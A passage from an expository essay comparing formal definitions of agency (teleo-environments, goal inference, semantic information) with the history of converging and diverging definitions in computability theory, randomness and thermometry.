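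The problem of the reversed sign is harder to dismiss, because it matters a great deal whether the chess player wants to win, especially to anyone trying to help her. The sign of an electric charge, by contrast, is only a convention, and physicists could swap "positive" and "negative" for every charge without changing any prediction.

### An environment with a success signal

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the environment is known and let the planner vary. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) instead assumes, in its main results, that the system plans perfectly but can have any beliefs about its environment.

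The observer knows the system's whole policy and interprets it by inventing an environment, which McGregor and colleagues call a *teleo-environment*. This environment receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings, possibly at random. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the system never sees. The system's supposed goal is to make success occur at least once. The teleo-environment therefore represents both what the system believes and what it wants. If no other policy has a higher probability of success there, the observer can consistently treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal. Like Biehl and Virgo's definition, this one does not depend on the real environment.

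*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. All policies do equally well in it, so any behavior is optimal for a system that believes it is there. Defining an agent as a system whose behavior is optimal for some goal and beliefs therefore makes every system an agent.

A stricter test would require a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. We could then work out exactly what the system does from its goal and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic.

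A random policy can't be the only optimal choice. Suppose a mouse goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Its probability of success is 0.8 times that of a mouse that always goes left, plus 0.2 times that of a mouse that always goes right. This average can't be higher than both of those probabilities, so at least one of the predictable mice does at least as well.

To test whether a system follows a given deterministic policy, the proof constructs an environment with random sensor readings and a success signal that comes with probability 3/4 at each step. If the system ever departs from the policy, the environment turns into the doom environment. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while any other system might depart from it before succeeding. Suppose there are two possible readings, and a thermostat follows the policy except that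 its third action is wrong after one particular pair of readings. That pair comes up with probability 1/4, and the first three steps bring no success with probability 1/64. The thermostat therefore fails with probability 1/256, so it does worse than one that follows the policy exactly.

On this interpretation, the system believes that it has no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. But the stricter definition still classifies systems poorly. It counts the rock in the pipe, the thermostat and, if it always plays its top-rated move, AlphaGo's network as agents, while excluding the mouse that sometimes makes random mistakes and the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random for good reason.

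McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for detecting agents by their behavior, and mention *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to overcome it. That method classifies some systems as devices, but only because the observer first chooses which goals to consider and how to weight them.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose a scout sends a message to a fort by pigeon. The pigeon arrives with probability 0.9, but the scout can't find out whether it did. The fort opens only its east gate if the pigeon arrives, and only its west gate if it doesn't. The scout then has time to carry a second copy to one gate. The east gate is more likely to be open, but the scout should go west, because the second copy matters only if the first was lost. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure. Someone who saw only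 the walk to the west gate might think the scout believed it was open. But the scout could equally well believe that it was probably closed and care only about getting the message through once.

McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic policies can fail when we limit what the system is capable of. Suppose a driver has to pass the first exit on a highway and take the second, but the exits look identical and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by. The driver will fail by always taking the exit or by never taking it. If the driver takes each exit with probability q, the probability of success is (1 − q)q, which is highest when q is 1/2, so the only optimal policy is to toss a coin at each exit. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like this could help explain why some interpretations are more natural than others, which their framework can't yet explain.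 But we can't tell from a system's behavior alone what else it could have done.

### Looking for the goal inside

We might be able to find a system's goal by examining its internal workings, but we would first have to decide how precisely to describe what we are looking for. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or would accept any other, whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, and which part it would choose if the cheese were separated from its proteins.

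We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, as when a tennis player wants to win a match within a certain time. Suppose cheeses differ in ten yes-or-no features, and a goal can require, forbid or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible goals. If the mouse eats one piece of cheese, 1,024 of these goals would have led it to do so, because for each feature the goal could either match that cheese or ignore the feature. More tests would rule out some of these goals, but only among those defined by features we had thought of.

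A goal may also be only partly inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to look for something yellow and so finds cheese. The mouse's goal depends partly on which things around it are yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a neural network's task can be recovered from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then used another classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful result, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

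That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. As they acknowledge, the result may reflect the limitations of the classifiers they used, although both kinds failed. Raw weights are difficult to interpret. For instance, a network's ten hidden units can be put in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing the function it computes. But the weights determine what a network does, so even if these classifiers couldn't identify its task from the weights, we usually could by giving the network points from both tasks and seeing which ones it separated correctly.

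The earlier research that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize used activations, the values inside a network while it runs, so a test on raw weights doesn't directly refute it. It is also doubtful that a network trained to separate points has any goal beyond the task its trainers had in mind.

### More environments, more interventions

We could also let the mouse choose between staying on the middle square and staying on the right one, which would help to distinguish cheese on the right from a cat on the left. A mouse that wants the cheese will choose the right square, while one that only wants to avoid the cat will have no preference.

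According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if we could observe an agent's optimal behavior under every possible set of rules for what actions do, we could work out its rewards except for harmless differences, such as whether they had all been doubled. The interventions in *Discovering Agents* rely on a similar idea.

These methods assume that the system responds optimally to each change. Without that assumption, more observations may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the chess player would do in every situation, and all of that behavior is consistent with her wanting to lose.

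We might try to measure the planner separately. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Everitt and colleagues (2025), who estimate an agent's capabilities in controlled conditions, work out the best it could do on a task with those capabilities, and compare this with its performance. If the agent falls short, it may not be fully pursuing the goal. But it might not have been trying during the capability tests either, in which case they underestimated its capabilities.

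Some assumption about how goals lead to behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, therefore seems unavoidable. People judge what others want and how rational they are, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. One such assumption might be that people are generally better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite. This may be part of what we mean by "want". We can't defend it by appealing to natural selection, because selection acts on behavior, and an animal that tried to get food would behave just like one that tried to avoid food but always did the opposite of what it intended.

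Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want would rule out the idea that the chess player wants to lose, but it wouldn't help much with someone who keeps smoking and keeps saying that they want to stop. They may want to stop but have trouble acting on it, or they may want to smoke and also want other people's approval. Both explanations fit the assumption.

### Survival as an end

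Living things seem to have at least one end that no observer gives them, because they die if they don't look after themselves. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to turn this idea into a measure that applies to any physical system.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert first consider whether evolution could explain a system's goals. A frog snaps at small black spots because this helped its ancestors catch flies, so we might say that a black spot means "fly" to the frog. But this explanation depends on the frog's history, and it doesn't apply to systems that never went through natural selection, such as an organism designed in a laboratory. They want a measure based only on what the system and its surroundings do now and in the future.

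They begin with *mutual information*, which measures how much the state of the system reveals about the state of its environment. If p(x, y) is the probability that the system starts in state x and the environment in state y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

This is zero if the two are independent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then define *viability* as the degree to which the system still exists. They measure it by negative entropy, so it is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states and low when it could be in any of a great many. For example, the molecules in a living body can be in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements possible in a decayed one.

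To find out whether the information matters, they imagine scrambling it by pairing systems with environments at random. The value of the information is the difference this makes to viability after some time τ:

ΔV = V(actual system at τ) − V(scrambled system at τ).

Moving rocks from one field to another doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air is in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a different forest, because it can't find that food.

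To keep the numbers small, suppose a living bird can be in 2 equally likely states and a dead one in 1,024. If every bird with an accurate memory survives, the entropy is 1 bit. If half of the relocated birds die, the entropy is 6.5 bits, with 1 bit for whether the bird is alive and an average of 5.5 bits for its exact state. The value of the birds' information is therefore −1 − (−6.5) = 5.5 bits.

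Some of a system's information may be useless to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits that don't affect its survival. To separate the useful information from the rest, they group states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell the states in a group apart. The *semantic information* is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the system's viability. In this example, it is 1 bit out of 1,001. Another version of the measure covers information that a system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it follows a trail of food.

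"Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics" suggests that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, which is information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. By this definition, a mouse is an agent and a rock is not. An ordinary thermostat isn't one either, because it would last about as long if its readings had nothing to do with the room. AlphaGo's network presumably isn't, since the computer running it keeps working whether AlphaGo wins or loses.

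However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They argue that this is better than choosing a goal, because viability is defined for every physical system and an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. They also hope that scientists will be able to derive the function from how a system and its environment behave. In the meantime, negative entropy is an imperfect choice, because a mouse frozen solid has lower entropy than a living one and would count as more viable.

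Survival also isn't the only end that animals have. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so its information about where the intruder is makes it less likely to survive, and the value of that information is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take a negative value to indicate that a system is mistaken or is using its information in a way that harms it, like a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away. But the bee has correctly located a threat and dealt with it. The value may become positive if we treat the whole colony as the system, so the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give the most semantic information, which would make the choice less arbitrary, but they leave this for future work.

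### Kripke's broken calculator

If physical systems such as bees have ends only relative to some choice, what a physical computer computes may also be relative to a choice. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a calculator shows 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. We would normally call this an error. But Kripke defines another operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If the manufacturer built the calculator to compute quus, it is working correctly.

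Real machines break down, and none can store numbers of unlimited length. A machine's actual behavior therefore never matches addition for all numbers, and we can't tell from that behavior alone which outputs are errors. Kripke argued that an output is an error only in relation to what the designer intended. We can't avoid this problem by saying that a calculator computes whatever function it would compute if it didn't break down, because we have to know what it is supposed to do before we can say what counts as breaking down.

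So a physical calculator needs an end as much as a thermostat does. This weakens the contrast between computing and agency, but it doesn't affect the definitions of the 1930s, which are about functions and tables of instructions. Addition would be computable even if every calculator were broken. The informal notion of an effective method also includes a standard of correctness, because the method has to give the right result only when someone follows it without error, but the instructions themselves provide that standard. If a clerk writes 5 where the table has 4, we can see the mistake without knowing what the sum is for.

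Whether a policy is optimal in a given teleo-environment is a mathematical question, like whether a given table computes addition, and neither answer depends on anyone's intentions. But every policy is optimal in some teleo-environment, whereas some functions aren't computed by any table. A definition of agents based on optimality can therefore exclude something only if it restricts the goals and beliefs we may attribute, and the mathematics of optimal behavior doesn't determine which restriction to choose.

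## Parts of computing theory where definitions did not converge

Computable functions of whole numbers have all three features discussed so far. People can compute them in finite mechanical steps, they are closed under composition, and we can say what a routine computes without referring to anyone's goals. We can see how much these features explain by looking at neighboring questions in computing theory where equally exact definitions have not all agreed.

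### Real numbers

In 1936 Turing defined a computable real number as one whose digits a machine can print one after another, but he did not define computable functions of real numbers. Braverman and Cook (2008) write in *Computing over the Reals* that these functions still have no single accepted model.

The difficulty is that a real number can have infinitely many digits, so a clerk could never finish reading the input. One solution is to work with approximations. In the *bit model*, which comes from a field called computable analysis, a program for f must be able to give f(x) to within 2^−n for any n. It can request x to within 2^−m for any m it needs. For example, to find e^x for x between −1 and 1, it can add up the first n + 1 terms of

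e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

For n of at least 4, Braverman and Cook show that it only needs to know x to within 2^−(n+4).

Another solution is to imagine a machine that can store real numbers exactly, as Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale did in 1989. A Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine can add, subtract, multiply, divide or compare two real numbers in one step.

The exponential function is computable in the bit model but not in the BSS model. A BSS machine performs only finitely many arithmetic operations before it stops, so its output is one polynomial in x divided by another. No such quotient equals e^x over a whole interval.

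By contrast, a BSS machine can check whether x = 0 in one step, but no program in the bit model can do so for every x. Suppose a program in the bit model has to output 1 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise, with an error of less than 1/3. When x is 0, every approximation it receives might be exactly 0. It must eventually give an answer close to 1, perhaps after requesting x to within 2^−50. But if x were 2^−51, 0 would also have been an acceptable approximation, so the program would have given the same answer, which would be wrong. For similar reasons, every function computable in the bit model is continuous.

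Both models therefore exclude functions that seem easy. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* (Braverman, 2018) proposes three changes to the BSS model that make it agree with the bit model about which sets of points are computable, whereas Church's and Turing's definitions agreed without any changes.

Ng, Tavana and Yang (2020) instead combine the two models in *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers*. They start with basic functions that include everything the bit model can compute, plus an exact test for zero, and build more by composition, primitive recursion and minimization, as Kleene did. They also design a machine in which an ordinary Turing machine directs infinitely many others, and prove that this machine computes the same functions. The methods of the 1930s still work here, but only after someone has chosen the basic operations, a choice that Turing's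 analysis of the clerk had settled for whole numbers.

The BSS model also works with other number systems. According to Braverman and Cook, it is equivalent to ordinary computability if its registers can hold only 0 or 1. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the real numbers rather than from another feature of the BSS model.

### Functions of functions

A *functional* is a function that takes other functions as inputs. For example, integration takes a function and gives the area under its graph. Functionals can be inputs to further functionals, and logicians call these successive levels *higher types*.

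*Notions of Computability at Higher Types I* (Longley 2003) lists some of the choices in defining a computable functional. The input function might have a value for every argument or only for some. We might have its program, or only a black box that returns its values. We might be able to make several calls to it at once, or only one at a time.

These choices can affect what is computable. Suppose f accepts 0 or 1, and for each input it returns "yes", returns "no" or runs forever. The functional called "parallel or" takes f and returns "yes" if f returns "yes" for at least one input, and "no" if f returns "no" for both. If we have the program for f, we can alternate between single steps of f(0) and f(1) until one of them returns "yes" or both return "no". But if f is a black box and we have to wait for each call to finish before making another, we might start with a call that runs forever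 and never discover that the other one returns "yes". Parallel or is therefore computable if we allow parallel calls, but not if calls must be sequential.

Longley points out that there is no clear informal notion of computability at higher types to help us choose between definitions, partly because there are several informal ideas of what a function is. The disagreements also get worse at each level. If two definitions accept different functionals at one level, the functionals they define at the next may not take the same inputs, which can make them difficult to compare at all. Definitions of agency present the same difficulty, since some apply to records of behavior and others to complete machines.

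At higher types, definitions of a computable functional converge on around six natural notions instead of one, by Longley's count. Each notion has many different mathematical characterizations, and Longley notes that many of the equivalence proofs are surprising because they relate constructions that look completely different.

### Concurrent processes

An operating system or a vending machine is meant to keep interacting with its surroundings, often while other processes are running, rather than calculate one answer and stop. We therefore can't describe what it does just by matching inputs to final outputs.

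Under *trace equivalence*, two processes are equivalent if they allow the same sequences of actions. *Bisimilarity* is stricter. It requires that whenever either process takes an action, the other can take the same action and reach a state that matches the first's new state in the same way.

Suppose one vending machine accepts a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. A second machine also accepts a coin, but then randomly enters a state in which it sells only tea or one in which it sells only coffee. Both machines allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first machine can still sell either drink, while the second can sell only one, which may not be the one the customer wants.

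In a 2001 survey, the computer scientist Rob van Glabbeek distinguished fifteen equivalences, even for fairly simple processes. Much of the disagreement between them comes from random or hidden choices like the second machine's. If each action leads from a given state to only one next state, processes with the same traces are always bisimilar, so trace equivalence, bisimilarity and every equivalence between them coincide.

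Researchers also lack an agreed account of what a process is. Abramsky (2014), in *What are the fundamental structures of concurrency?*, answers his own question with "We still don't know!" Concurrency has no equivalent of Church's thesis, and Abramsky thinks new formal languages for describing processes are too easy to invent because they face too few constraints. The mathematician André Weil said that finding definitions in algebraic number theory was like carving hard rock, while in another field it was like sculpting snow, and Abramsky considers concurrency closer to the second case.

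Yet Abramsky considers the field successful in many ways. Researchers in areas such as computer security and biology have used its tools, including bisimilarity. He used to think the large number of formal languages might be a scandal, but he is no longer sure. He leaves open whether researchers have not yet found the right foundations or whether the subject has none.

### When two algorithms are the same

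Church's and Turing's definitions specify which functions are computable, but many algorithms can compute the same function. The logician Richard Shore asked for a definition of "algorithm" that would specify when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition exists. In the same year, Dershowitz and Gurevich derived a version of the Church–Turing thesis from axioms, so they are not generally pessimistic about formalizing informal notions.

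People can disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. An example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. Modern textbooks usually divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder. For 1,000 and 10, Euclid's version takes 99 subtractions and the modern one takes a single division. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but a programmer who needs a fast answer might not consider them the same.

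We can't settle this by translating both versions into Turing machines. The difference could disappear if the machine represents numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide is then by repeated subtraction, but it remains if the machine uses decimal long division. We would have to decide how much detail matters before choosing the translation.

Whether two programs implement the same algorithm also depends on what the algorithm is for. Suppose we want to compute f(g(x)), where g(x) is a long string of characters. One program computes all of g(x), stores it and then applies f. Another saves memory by storing almost none of g(x) and recomputing each character whenever f needs it, which can take much longer. For some purposes the difference is an implementation detail, but on a device with very little memory it could determine whether the program works at all.

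Even for one person with one purpose, "the same algorithm" may not be a transitive relation: A could be the same as B, and B the same as C, without A being the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting the papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This method is mergesort if every stack has one paper, and insertion sort if all the papers are in one stack. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough of these changes lead from mergesort to insertion sort, which most people consider different.

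The 2023 paper *Execution traces and reduction sequences* proposes defining an algorithm by the steps its programs go through. Two programs then express the same algorithm if their records of steps match. This definition is precise, but whether two records match depends on how finely we divide the steps.

*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski 2025, revised November 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. We turn one program into another through a series of transformations, each of which must preserve what every program computes, not just the programs we are comparing. The length of a series is the description length of its most complicated transformation, and the distance between two programs is the length of the shortest series connecting them. Adding a comment is a simple transformation. But no simple transformation can replace a program with whichever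 program we choose that computes the same function, because no general method can check whether two programs do.

Doubrovinski proves that every computable function has pairs of programs that are as far apart as we like. But only the most complicated change in a series counts towards the distance, so small changes never add up to a large one. If each increase in the size of Blass's stacks is a small change, then mergesort and insertion sort are close together. This distance avoids the problem with chains of small changes, but it may not satisfy someone who thinks the two sorting methods are very different. Doubrovinski hoped to show that only his distance meets a few simple conditions, but he leaves the question open.

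### Random sequences

Definitions of randomness have converged in only one respect. If every second digit in an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is 0 and a fair coin determines the rest, the sequence isn't random. There are three ways to show this.

- **Tests.** A fair coin would put 0 in the first i even-numbered places with probability 2^−i. Our sequence has this property for every i, although the probability becomes as small as we like.
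- **Incompressibility.** A program can leave out the digits in the even-numbered places, so it can produce the first n digits from only about n/2 bits.
- **Betting.** A gambler who stakes everything on 0 at each even-numbered place, with fair odds, doubles their money every time.

In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for infinite binary sequences using tests. A test is a list of sets of these sequences, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, that meets two conditions. A fair coin has a probability of at most 2^−i of producing a sequence in Uᵢ, and a single program lists, for every i, the finite beginnings that guarantee a sequence is in Uᵢ. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if no test has it in all of its sets.

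Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, explain how the other two approaches lead to the same class. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(first n digits) ≥ n − c.

K measures description length on machines where no program is the beginning of another. Ordinary description length doesn't work for defining randomness because, for any fixed amount, every infinite sequence has infinitely many beginnings that can be compressed by more than that amount. Schnorr also proved that the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those on which no betting strategy of a certain kind can win unlimited money.

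This looks very much like the convergence of the 1930s, but Schnorr didn't think Martin-Löf's definition was the right one. The betting strategies in his own theorem only have to be computable from below, which means a program can produce increasingly accurate lower bounds on the gambler's money after each possible series of digits but may never show how close they are to the true amount. Schnorr asked why the strategies shouldn't have to be fully computable. He also objected that a gambler's winnings could grow so slowly that nobody could tell they were unbounded.

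Requiring betting strategies to be computable gives *computable randomness*. Also requiring winnings to grow at a rate we can recognize gives *Schnorr randomness*. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse is true. Schnorr also gave an equivalent definition of Schnorr randomness in terms of tests. Other researchers later found a test definition of computable randomness and compression definitions of both notions, so each notion has its own group of equivalent definitions. The notions all use the same agreed concept of computability but differ in which parts of a test or betting strategy have to be computable.

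A recent result has added to the disagreement. The strategies described so far bet on the digits in order. A sequence is *Kolmogorov–Loveland random* if no computable strategy can win unlimited money on it, even by choosing which digit to bet on next. Some researchers conjectured that this was the same as Martin-Löf randomness, and the question was still open when Franklin and Porter wrote. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger. They divided the digits into blocks and required each block to satisfy certain equations about whether sums of its digits are odd or even. All the resulting sequences fail the same Martin-Löf test, but almost all of them are Kolmogorov–Loveland random.

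Some researchers regard Martin-Löf randomness as the correct formalization of the intuitive idea of randomness. *Randomness* (2015) compares this claim, known as the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, to the Church–Turing thesis. Porter disagrees in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), arguing that we should not judge definitions of randomness by whether they capture a single intuitive conception.

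The different notions of randomness are useful because they distinguish between theorems in ways a single definition could not. Many theorems in probability and analysis state that something is true of almost every number or sequence. Franklin and Porter describe research that replaces "almost every" with "every random", and the notion of randomness required depends on the theorem.

### Which features mattered

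The bit model and the BSS model both define computability for functions of real numbers. In both models, the composition of two computable functions is computable, and neither definition refers to goals. Yet e^x is computable in the bit model but not in the BSS model, so closure under composition and the absence of goals are not enough to make definitions converge.

Adding finite mechanical steps is not enough to produce agreement either. Both versions of Euclid's method are ordinary routines for whole numbers and have all three features. People agree about which function they compute but not about whether they are the same algorithm. The three features may help explain why people agree about which functions are computable, but they don't settle every question about computation.

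These cases also don't show that any of the features is necessary for convergence. Definitions can converge without finite inputs, even though infinite inputs seem to be why the definitions for real numbers disagree. The three approaches to Martin-Löf randomness agree, and every sequence they classify is infinite. Braverman and Cook also list three definitions of a computable set of points in the bit model that are equivalent for every bounded set.

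Most of these cases differ from ordinary computability in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate a single cause. Functionals can take infinite inputs, but a definition must also specify how a routine may use them. Concurrent processes involve both interaction and hidden choices. Two comparisons come closer to isolating a cause. The BSS model matches ordinary computability when its registers hold only 0 or 1, which points to infinite precision. Many process equivalences coincide when there are no random or hidden choices, which points to unpredictable choices, so the two comparisons don't suggest a common explanation.

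These cases provide even less evidence about ends. Whether two algorithms are the same can depend on someone's purpose, but an algorithm doesn't need a purpose of its own, whereas an agent seems to. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that referring to ends would prevent definitions of agency from converging.

Greater precision alone may not make definitions of agency agree. The two models of real computation are completely precise, yet they provably disagree. Definitions of agency may also be useful before they agree. Bisimilarity and Schnorr randomness are both useful, although each is only one of many competing notions.

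Higher types and randomness also suggest that researchers could set a more modest goal than a single definition and look for several notions of agency, each with independent definitions that are provably equivalent. None of the four definitions of agency compared earlier has yet been proved equivalent to an independent definition.

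## First reading: the research is immature

In 1930 a logician could have argued that "effective method" had no exact meaning. Mathematicians had used such methods since antiquity, but nobody had managed to say what they all had in common. By 1937 several exact definitions existed, and they picked out the same functions. If research on agency is where research on computability was in 1930, the present disagreement is expected at an early stage and is no reason to doubt that there is a single notion to find.

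### From Hilbert's question to Turing's answer

In a lecture in Paris in 1900, Hilbert asked for a single process that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is easy for some equations, such as 6x + 9y = 5, which has no solution because 3 divides the left side but not the right. In 1917 Hilbert told the Swiss Mathematical Society that "decidability by a finite number of operations" needed study in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had looked for a mechanical test for first-order logic in 1903, without success.

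Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann probably gave the decision problem its name, in a lecture in Göttingen in May 1921. He wanted complete instructions for settling any logical or mathematical statement, with "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation". But he still had no analysis of what a computational procedure was (Mancosu and Zach, 2015, *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 Lecture on the Decision Problem*).

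The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons why logicians cared about the problem. They believed that logic could express all of mathematics, so a decision method would in principle answer every mathematical question. They could also use the method to test whether a system of axioms was consistent, by checking whether a statement and its negation were both provable. Contradictions in set theory had made consistency an urgent concern.

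During the 1920s they found methods for parts of first-order logic. One covers formulas whose predicates each describe a single object, such as "is red" and "is round". With k predicates there are only 2^k kinds of object, so we can test a formula by checking each combination of kinds that could exist. Take "if something is red and something is round, then something is both". Two predicates give four kinds of object and 15 possible combinations of kinds. The formula is false when there are red things that aren't round, round things that aren't red, and nothing else, so it isn't valid.

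Partial solutions like this one didn't require a general definition of "method", but proving that no general method existed did. John von Neumann suspected in 1927 that there was none, but wrote that "no clue whatsoever exists" about how to prove it.

Turing's definition turns every method into a finite table, which can be written on another machine's tape. This suggested a way to prove that some problems can't be solved by any method. In a modern version of the argument, suppose a machine H could tell, from any machine's table and input, whether that machine would eventually stop. We could then build a machine D that reads a machine's table and uses H to find out whether that machine would stop if given its own table as input. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D reads its own table, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H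 can't exist.

To apply this to logic, we write a formula stating that if a machine follows a certain table from a certain starting tape, it eventually stops. We can write it so that it is valid exactly when the machine stops, so a test for validity would do the job of H. Both parts of the argument need the definition, because without it D would have no table to read and the formula would have no fixed kind of step to describe.

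The search for a definition of computability took 19 years, counting from Hilbert's 1917 lecture, but logicians spent hardly any of that time reconciling rival definitions. *Step by recursive step* (Sieg, 2014) dates the public announcement of Church's thesis to April 1935, about a year after Church first formulated it. By Turing's 1937 proof, logicians had gone from no accepted general definition to several equivalent ones in about three years. Agency already has several precise definitions that disagree. Computability largely skipped that stage, so the history of temperature is a closer match for agency.

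### Rival thermometers

Early thermometers contained different liquids. They all agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had marked them that way, but they disagreed in between. Lecture notes from NYU on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer give these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
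| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

No one could check directly which liquid was right. To work out the temperature from the height of a liquid, we need a law connecting the two, and to test that law we already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Definitions of agency face a similar problem. We would like to test them on hard cases such as the thermostat, but we wanted a definition partly so that we could classify those cases.

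Physicists got out of the circle gradually:

1. They began with sensations of hot and cold and trusted instruments that matched them in clear cases. The instruments then corrected the sensations. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in ice water, but a thermometer gives one reading.
2. They chose fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and used them to put numbers on a scale.
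3. They extended the scale by comparing different kinds of instrument. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The NYU notes quote Chang's description of such results as a "consistent ring of measurement methods".
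4. In the 1840s Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, instead of asking which kind was true. Mercury thermometers made of different glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports. Regnault used mercury thermometers in establishing that air thermometers were reliable, a move that, according to the NYU study questions, Chang thinks needs justifying.
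5. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. In the version he settled on in 1854, if an ideal heat engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives out heat Q₂ to a cold one, the ratio of their temperatures is Q₁/Q₂. Physicists could then correct the air thermometer itself.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people relied on an imperfect standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. Agreement at each stage was useful but did not guarantee accuracy. The modern value for the freezing point of mercury is −38.8°C, so all of Pouillet's instruments were more than a degree out.

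### Regnault's test applied to agency

Regnault changed the glass in mercury thermometers and found that their readings changed. We can test definitions of agency the same way, by changing the parts that look arbitrary, and their results also change. The classification of a thermostat in *Agents and Devices* depends on the list of goals, the rock's MEG score depends on the list of possible outputs, and the result in *Discovering Agents* depends on the choice of mechanism variables.

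Biehl and Virgo's definition does better, because whether a machine counts as an agent depends only on the machine. But passing Regnault's test is not enough, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would also pass it, and Biehl and Virgo's definition counts the rock as an agent.

A supporter of the first reading can reply that these are ordinary faults in early instruments. Researchers might agree on a standard list of goals, for example, much as physicists agreed on fixed points.

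But definitions of agency disagree more deeply than thermometers do. The mercury and alcohol thermometers in the table above differ by as much as 6 degrees, but they always agree about which of two baths is warmer, so a conversion chart can translate one scale into the other. Definitions of agency disagree even about the order. MEG ranks the thermostat above a mouse that sometimes makes random mistakes, while *Discovering Agents* ranks the mouse higher if it would adapt to changes, so no conversion chart can translate between the two.

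Physicists could also check which of two bodies was hotter without a thermometer, because heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one. We know of no comparable process that would show which of two systems is more of an agent.

### How long the search has lasted

Formal work on purpose is older than the four definitions. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They then divided purposeful behavior by whether it uses feedback, and feedback by whether it involves prediction. A cat chasing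 a mouse uses predictive feedback, because it runs toward where the mouse is going to be.

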